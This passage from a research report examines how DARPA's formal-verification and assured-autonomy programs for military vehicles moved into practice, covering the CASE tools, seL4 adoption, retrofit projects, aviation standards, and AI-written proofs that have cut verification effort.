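| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

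The product predicted safety only slightly better than the position and heading monitor alone, but it was much less overconfident. Squaring it removed the overconfidence but led to more unnecessary warnings. Logistic regression did slightly better than the product on all three measures. The Bayesian method predicted safety best, but its calibration error and overconfidence were larger than the product's. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method both need data from the two monitors together, so teams can't develop and tune the monitors separately.

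A vehicle can stay safe when an assumption fails, because a proof may exclude some safe behaviour. Here, the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of the runs that violated the assumptions, so low confidence was a useful warning.

### Trials in water

DARPA reported that the underwater teams had integrated their technologies into a demonstration vehicle, which completed its test mission using much less time and energy. It gave no figures and did not say whether the test took place in water. Stojcsics and colleagues left the move to a real BlueROV2 for future work, and the BlueROV2 example in Vanderbilt University's 2023 release of the toolchain still used a simulator.

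Outside the program, *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) describes sea trials of a learned controller on a BlueROV2 Heavy in a Marseille harbour. The obstacles were simulated to protect the vehicle, so the trials tested control in real water but not the detection of real obstacles.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions

The evidence comes from several simulated underwater vehicles and, for the detectors and most of ReSonAte's results, from simulated cars.

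| Question | Proved | Tested or inspected | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A limit on the error of two combined monitors, under stated conditions | Combined confidence in 194 underwater runs; risk estimates in 608 car runs | Safeguards fail independently under the measured conditions |
| Components | In the model, the pipe-following controller is safe for 30 seconds if both assumptions hold | Steering networks on one new pipe; detectors on cars; the thruster-fault system | Calibration data represent conditions the networks can handle |
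| Platform | Nothing | Processing times on desktop computers | The vehicle's own computer runs the monitors on time |
| Build | Nothing | Records linking networks to their training data | Software on a real vehicle behaves as it did in simulation |
| Environment | Nothing | Simulated rain, painted lines, stuck fins and weak thrusters | The simulators resemble the sea |

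## What moved into practice

Vanderbilt's underwater toolchain still ran on a simulator in 2023, whereas HACMS software had flown on a full-size helicopter by 2015. A successful demonstration doesn't mean that anyone went on to rely on the technology, though. DARPA often uses the word "transition" for what happened afterwards, and the word covers four outcomes that need different evidence:

- Follow-on research, in which a sponsor pays to develop the ideas further.
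- Tools in use, where an organisation outside the original team applies a tool to its own work. Publishing the source code makes this possible but doesn't show that it happened.
- Products and fielded vehicles that customers or armed services operate.
- Rules for procurement or certification that require formal proofs or accept them as evidence.

HACMS led to a great deal of follow-on research and some use of its tools. There is much less public evidence that its results were used in fielded military vehicles or led to new procurement rules.

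### The HACMS transition studies

During Phase 3, HACMS researchers worked with existing military programs to find out where else their methods could help. Fisher and colleagues list studies of small ground robots, kits that make military trucks drive themselves, the operator interface for shipboard control systems, networked weapons, and satellites.

Every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies would suit the system, and some also applied them to part of it. The tools' developers often worked on these trials with engineers who knew the system, so the technology reached some of its intended users. But a report or a partial trial doesn't commit a military program to changing its system.

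DARPA's later accounts are more positive but not much more specific. Its online case study says that the tools have moved to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies. It also says that DARPA successfully applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, but it doesn't name any satellite or truck in service that depends on them.

In December 2023, DARPA named HACMS its "10 Year Game Changer". Trustworthy Systems, which took part in HACMS, describes this as recognition for the program with the greatest impact after ten years. Because DARPA sponsored HACMS, the choice reflects its own judgement of the program's influence and isn't evidence of use in the field.

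Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) gave a less positive assessment in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, an article on the US Army's website. They described HACMS and similar collaborations as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Mills was the Army's adviser to DARPA's director and the article strongly favours formal methods, so they had little reason to understate the adoption of these methods.

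### CASE and the BriefCASE tools

The most direct continuation of the aircraft work was DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) program. Collins Aerospace led a project that included Data61, the University of Kansas, Kansas State University and the company Adventium. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, Cofer (2022) described its aim as making the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental". This was a sensible next step because Boeing's engineers had needed extensive help to combine the HACMS tools.

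The project's BriefCASE tools guide an engineer from a security requirement to running software:

1. A tool analyses the AADL model and proposes security requirements, and the engineer decides which ones to adopt.
2. The engineer chooses a change to the architecture, such as adding a filter for incoming messages. BriefCASE changes the model and records the reason in the assurance case.
3. A tool called SPLAT generates the new component's code from its contract, along with a proof that the code meets the contract.
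4. AGREE checks that the contracts fit together, while a tool called Awas traces where information can flow.
5. A tool called HAMR generates the code that connects the components, for Linux or seL4.
6. Resolute assembles the evidence into an assurance case and updates it when the model changes.

Rockwell Collins had reported no proof that the Little Bird's critical components met their contracts. SPLAT closed this gap by generating code from the contracts. It can also generate code in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. SPLAT covers only components that engineers can specify in such contracts, and they still write others by hand or keep old code for them.

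HAMR addressed another weakness. In HACMS, the team believed that Trusted Build created only the communication paths in the model, but had no proof. HAMR produces a formal description of the paths in the generated code, and an automatic solver checks two conditions:

connection in the model ⇒ matching path in the code

path between components in the code ⇒ matching connection in the model

The second condition is the important one for security because it rules out undeclared paths, such as one from a camera program to the flight controls. The check relies on HAMR's own record of which piece of code corresponds to which part of the model. It covers only where data can flow, so it would not detect a component that calculates the wrong value or misses a deadline.

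CAmkES and seL4 handle the remaining steps, as they did in HACMS. *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Cofer, 2021) presents the proofs for HAMR, CAmkES and seL4 as one chain from the model to the running system. This argument is much more complete than the one HACMS had, provided that every proof applies to the hardware and kernel version in use.

### Testing CASE on a drone and a helicopter cockpit

The project based its experimental platform on the Super Bat, a small fixed-wing drone. The drone's mission computer ran UxAS, mission-planning software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Collins team left UxAS unverified, ran it in a Linux virtual machine, and added protective components around it.

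For the final demonstration, in December 2021 in Huntsville, Alabama, the team used Collins's Common Avionics Architecture System, an existing cockpit system for military aircraft. The team wanted to connect pilots' and soldiers' tablets wirelessly without giving attackers a way into the rest of the avionics, so it routed the wireless traffic through an existing video-processing module, which acted as a guard.

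| Platform | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Malformed messages from the ground station | A filter blocks them |
| Drone | Malicious code in UxAS plans a route through a forbidden zone | A geofence monitor detects the route and triggers a return to base |
| Drone | Altered ground station software sends malicious requests | Attestation detects the alteration |
| Cockpit | False ADS-B broadcasts create an aircraft that isn't there | A monitor flags the traffic |
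| Cockpit | Malicious software runs on a soldier's tablet | Attestation detects it |
| Cockpit | A malformed message tries to inject code into an onboard database unit | A filter blocks it |
| Cockpit | An infected tablet tries to overload the avionics network | A monitor guards the network |

In attestation, one computer measures the software on another and compares the result with an approved version. The HACMS proofs assumed that the ground station was trustworthy. The CASE drone uses attestation to check part of that assumption, because it can detect changes to the station's software. It still can't detect an authorised operator who uses the approved software with bad intentions.

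The ADS-B monitor is also relevant to Assured Autonomy, whose collision-avoidance system used the same kind of broadcast to locate the other aircraft. Even a well-verified avoidance planner would respond to a nonexistent aircraft if it accepted a false broadcast.

Cofer reported that the evaluation team's attacks were ineffective against the hardened drone, but the evaluators had developed those attacks on the unprotected version. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the HACMS assessments, in which the Red Team had six weeks to look for new ways into the rebuilt vehicles.

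The drone had the same gap in its kernel proofs as the HACMS quadcopter, because both ran a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor. Cofer fairly describes the design as an end-to-end chain, but the chain was incomplete for this computer.

Collins published the BriefCASE tools as open-source software, with a tutorial and a ready-made virtual machine, and taught a session on them at the 2022 seL4 summit. The cockpit demonstration came close to a real product because it used existing avionics. But neither presentation reports that Collins added the protections to aircraft in service.

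### PROVERS and the seL4 community

BriefCASE still required engineers to understand contracts and architecture models. DARPA's next program in this line, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), aims to make formal methods accessible to ordinary engineers and build them into the normal design process. Collins leads one of its projects, INSPECTA, which builds on the CASE tools and seL4.

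PROVERS also funds Proofcraft's work to extend the correctness proof for the seL4 kernel's real-time version from RISC-V to 64-bit Arm processors. A vehicle developer could then limit each program's processor time on hardware that is much more common than RISC-V.

Other governments have paid for seL4 research too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the isolation proofs for 64-bit Arm. Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency for cybersecurity research, funds Proofcraft and the company Kry10 to adapt seL4 for complex systems that control physical equipment. This funding suggests that public bodies expect to need the kernel, although it is still for research.

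The seL4 Foundation, formed in 2020, lets companies, governments and universities develop the kernel together. Without it, a company might hesitate to build a long-lived product on software from a single research group. The foundation held its annual summit in Vancouver in September 2026.

One commercial user is the Chinese carmaker NIO, which has used seL4 in SkyOS, its operating system for cars. Commercial use is a different kind of evidence from a research grant because a carmaker has to maintain the software for its customers, though using seL4 doesn't make a whole car secure.

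The HACMS aircraft, the Army ground vehicles and the CASE platforms all ran the seL4 kernel, but they were demonstrators. DARPA's published accounts of the HACMS technology do not name a military vehicle in regular service that runs it. Classified or unpublicised use is possible, so the public record cannot show how widely the armed services have adopted seL4.

### Retrofitting existing weapons

In 2017, Fisher and colleagues hoped that engineers could protect existing vehicles the way builders strengthen old houses against earthquakes. They called this a "cyber-retrofit". DARPA is now trying it on operational military systems.

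Several programs after HACMS developed tools for problems in old systems. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a web page last updated in April 2025, lists CASE and PROVERS alongside programs for modernising large, old codebases, dividing software into compartments and translating C into Rust, a safer language. Another program, Assured Micropatching, addresses embedded software whose source code is no longer available.

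In a 2024 test of Assured Micropatching, the Army used the Polaris MRZR, the same model of ground vehicle that had been part of Assured Autonomy. Mills and colleagues report that attackers who broke into the vehicle could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. Their article does not describe the attacks or how long they lasted, so the result is hard to compare with HACMS.

DARPA's largest attempt at adoption is the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, in which it shares the cost of retrofit projects with the armed services. According to the program's web page, each project will last about 24 months. The projects are meant to measure the security gained and the cost, time and expertise required. DARPA plans to turn the findings into a guide for other military programs.

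The Air Force was the first service to name a platform. In June 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the service would bring formal methods into the MQ-9 Reaper program. The Reaper is a large armed drone. A 24-month project starting then would end in mid-2027. The announcement commits the Air Force to work on an operational aircraft, which goes further than the HACMS transition studies, but it doesn't show that verified software is already flying on Reapers in service.

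The other services' plans were less definite. In September 2025, Mills and colleagues wrote that the Army was considering a line of acquisitions instead of a single vehicle, and that the Navy was also participating. They suggested two autonomous ships as possible further candidates. DARPA lists NASA as another partner in the pilot projects.

DARPA created the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator for smaller efforts. It funds defence contractors and tool developers to work together for 18 months. A red team attacks the system before and after the change, so the results should be directly comparable. Military Embedded Systems reported that Kathleen Fisher, who by then headed the DARPA office responsible, announced the scheme at a meeting meant to attract new users from the defence industry.

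Evidence of routine use is firmer for a narrower kind of tool. DARPA reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives already use tools from its Resilient Software Systems portfolio, which includes programs that automatically generate secure parsers. A parser reads incoming data and checks its format, and attackers often get into systems through faulty parsers. A generated parser is far easier to adopt than a new operating system because engineers can install it by replacing one part of an existing program.

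The weaknesses the Red Team found in the final HACMS vehicles give reason for caution about DARPA's very high expectations for formal methods. Mills and colleagues cite DARPA's estimate that broad use of these methods could eliminate 80% to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. At the same meeting for contractors, DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, declared it "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era".

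### What became of the Assured Autonomy tools

The Assured Autonomy tools are still used, mostly in research. The University of California, Berkeley, publishes VerifAI and Scenic as open-source software. Its researchers also worked with an American motoring association, using the tools to choose simulated scenarios, which they then reproduced with an autonomous car on a test track. The work is useful evidence that the tools can work beyond taxiing aircraft, but it was a research collaboration.

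Verisig and Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain remained research tools. The published work on the Assured Autonomy tools does not document a fielded vehicle that depends on any of them for approval or safe operation.

DARPA's successor program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), changes the design of the learned component itself by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which draws conclusions using explicit rules. For example, a network might identify a road, a crowd and a landing area in a camera image, while a symbolic planner applies the rule that the aircraft must not fly over the crowd.

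This could make compositional assurance easier, because engineers can state and check the planner's rules. But the network must still recognise the crowd, and the planner's rules cannot correct for people the network never reports. ANSR's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task", according to CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity. It is hard to write a contract for such a task, so a system-level proof may cover only some of what the system's users want.

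ANSR is itself a research program. In September 2025, Mills and colleagues still grouped it with DARPA's new efforts and suggested that the Army help guide it. Their list also included SAFRON, which studies robots controlled by large general-purpose AI models, and SABER, which studies attacks against military AI systems.

### Aviation standards for machine learning

Aviation standards are another route into practice, because manufacturers need an accepted way to show that a learned component is safe. Assured Autonomy's run-time assurance work adopted ASTM F3269, whose first version dates from 2017, before the program's research began. The program therefore could not have inspired the original standard, but it did provide examples of how to apply it.

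The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983, a development and certification process for aircraft products that contain machine learning. Darren Cofer has served on the SAE committee involved, so he could have brought lessons from the program into its discussions, but his membership alone does not show that the committee adopted any of them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also offers guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. It calls for evidence about training data, the learning process and operating conditions. These topics overlap with the work at Vanderbilt and Collins, but other researchers were studying them too. A stronger claim of influence would require a provision traceable to the program's results.

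Certification rules for conventional airborne software allowed formal proofs before HACMS began. A 2011 supplement to DO-178C explains how developers may use formal methods in place of some tests, but it does not require them to do so.

### Did procurement calls come to demand proofs?

In 2017, Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military agencies would require proofs of correctness in new procurement calls and companies would develop the skills and tools to win the contracts. The companies could then use the same skills for civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers.

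Eight years later, advocates were still asking for the cycle's first step. Major General Jake Kwon, the Army headquarters' director of strategic operations, told Mills and colleagues that formal methods "should start at the outset of the formal requirements process". His recommendation suggests that Army programs did not yet routinely require formal methods. In April 2025, DARPA also wrote that broad adoption was still needed.

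Individual contracts may well have required proofs, particularly in research programs, but the evidence does not show that proofs became a normal condition for buying military systems. The capstone's planned guide will give engineers a method, but contracting officers do not have to require its use.

The capstone also aims to change incentives by speeding up the "authority to operate", the formal decision that a military computer system is secure enough to use. A related DARPA program, Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), developed tools to help officials evaluate assurance evidence. If a proof reliably shortened approval, contractors might provide one even when their contracts didn't require it. The benefit depends on officials accepting the proof in place of other evidence, since an extra document to review could slow approval.

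### Expertise

The HACMS managers also gave reasons why adoption might be difficult, starting with the shortage of experts. They cited a 2006 study that estimated that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide had expertise in formal methods. Many techniques were usable only by researchers with doctorates.

AI has reduced the specialist work needed to write a proof. Galois, which built the quadcopter's autopilot, tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on interactive theorem proving. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed an expert as its "project manager". Newer models have since completed far larger proofs.

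People still have to decide what the software should do and whether the formal model describes it properly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs take less work. They give the example of an engineer at Anthropic who asked an AI model to formalise some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. These fixes were valuable, but they didn't establish that the software was correct.

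Their company sells expertise in specification, so it has an interest in this argument, but HACMS supports the argument. The aircraft that violated its geofence and the ground vehicle that hit obstacles had problems with their specifications or models, and more proof writers would not have helped. Even if AI writes every line of the proof, a team needs vehicle engineers who know how brakes behave on wet ground and proof experts who know how to state such an assumption precisely.

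### Effort

The cost of writing proofs was the obstacle with the clearest numbers in 2017. Fisher and colleagues compared several verified systems:

| System | Code and proof | Development time | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years | 227 processor cycles to send a message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines combined | 3 person-years | Its programs ran 7% to 12% slower than those from an optimising compiler |
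| FSCQ file system | 24,000 lines combined | Under 5 person-years | 80% of the speed of an unverified system |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines combined | 0.5 person-years | 24% slower on ten popular websites |

They concluded from such projects that engineers should not try to verify existing code. Writing a program and its proof together was easier because the developers could choose a design that suited the proof. This was a serious limitation for military retrofits, where most of the software already exists.

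Three results in the autumn of 2026 have changed the picture:

| Developers | What they proved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Programs that call 123 open-source libraries at 239 entry points finish without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions | Inputs under 64 MB; a model of RISC-V processors and Linux |
| Google DeepMind | Security properties of Signal's message encryption, down to Arm machine code | A test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library |
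| Zellic and V12 | The behaviour of a complete Linux program on an Intel-type processor, from launch to exit | One thread, one specific processor model and no outside interference |

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models wrote 180 million lines of proof. That averages about 1.5 million lines per library, three times the size of the seL4 proof in Fisher's table. Anthropic also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Comparing line counts exaggerates the achievement somewhat, because these proofs are about machine code, which tends to make proofs long, and they show freedom from crashes, a much weaker property than seL4's full correctness. But at the rate people wrote proofs in 2017, nobody would have attempted proofs on this scale for ordinary libraries.

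In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proved properties of the unmodified software behind the Signal messaging app. These include authentication, which assures each side of the other's identity, and forward secrecy, which protects old messages if an attacker later steals a key. A similar proof for a drone's command link could remove some of the communications weaknesses that the HACMS Red Team found.

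The proof contains about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are more than twice the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. Some of them are reusable, since a description of an Arm processor can serve many programs. Human effort now goes into checking that the specifications and descriptions are correct, because a proof checker can only verify the proof built on them.

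Zellic's project is relevant to computers like the Little Bird's, which used an Intel processor. Leip (2026) explained in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that even a simple program on such a machine runs complicated code before it reaches its main function. One text-comparison routine had 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version. The project began in mid-September 2026, and its proof came out on 30 October.

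AI has therefore made it much easier to prove properties of existing libraries and application code, and the old advice against verifying such code no longer holds in general. These three results don't cover device drivers, a kernel's handling of interrupts, several programs sharing a vehicle's computer, or the physical model that a collision monitor or geofence needs.

### Performance

Fisher and colleagues saw no reason for verified code to be slow. Developers speed up programs by adding special routines for common cases, but each routine used to require more proof work, so researchers tended to stop adding them once the program was fast enough. The slowdown for seL4's most important message operation was about 10%.

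This obstacle matters less now that AI can verify optimised code without changing it. The text-comparison routine in Zellic's proof uses special instructions that process many bytes at once, and Google DeepMind left Signal's code unmodified. A developer can keep the fast version, and the only extra work is the proof.

A verified architecture can still slow a vehicle's software. Messages must pass through filters and cross partition boundaries, and virtual machines need memory and processor time. The Little Bird's pilots noticed no difference, but a small drone may have less computing power to spare. Monitors for neural networks can need more computing resources, as they did in the ReSonAte car experiments.

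### Time to market

The last obstacle was delay. Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs of correctness to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, legal liability or insurance required them. They saw more immediate promise in tools that prove less but give quick answers. Facebook's Infer, for example, could check most code changes for certain errors in under ten minutes, so developers could use it before accepting each change.

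AI makes stronger proofs possible in less time, as Zellic's six-week effort shows. It could also help engineers repair proofs after software updates, which matters for vehicles that stay in service for decades. No regulator demanded proofs for the free libraries in Anthropic's project, so the old forecast now looks too pessimistic for basic safety properties.

A military system takes longer because engineers must also understand the old design, test the new software on the vehicle and obtain approval. DARPA has allowed 18 months for the smaller retrofit projects and 24 for projects like the Reaper's. If AI removes most of the proof-writing time, those other tasks will determine how soon a verified system can enter service.
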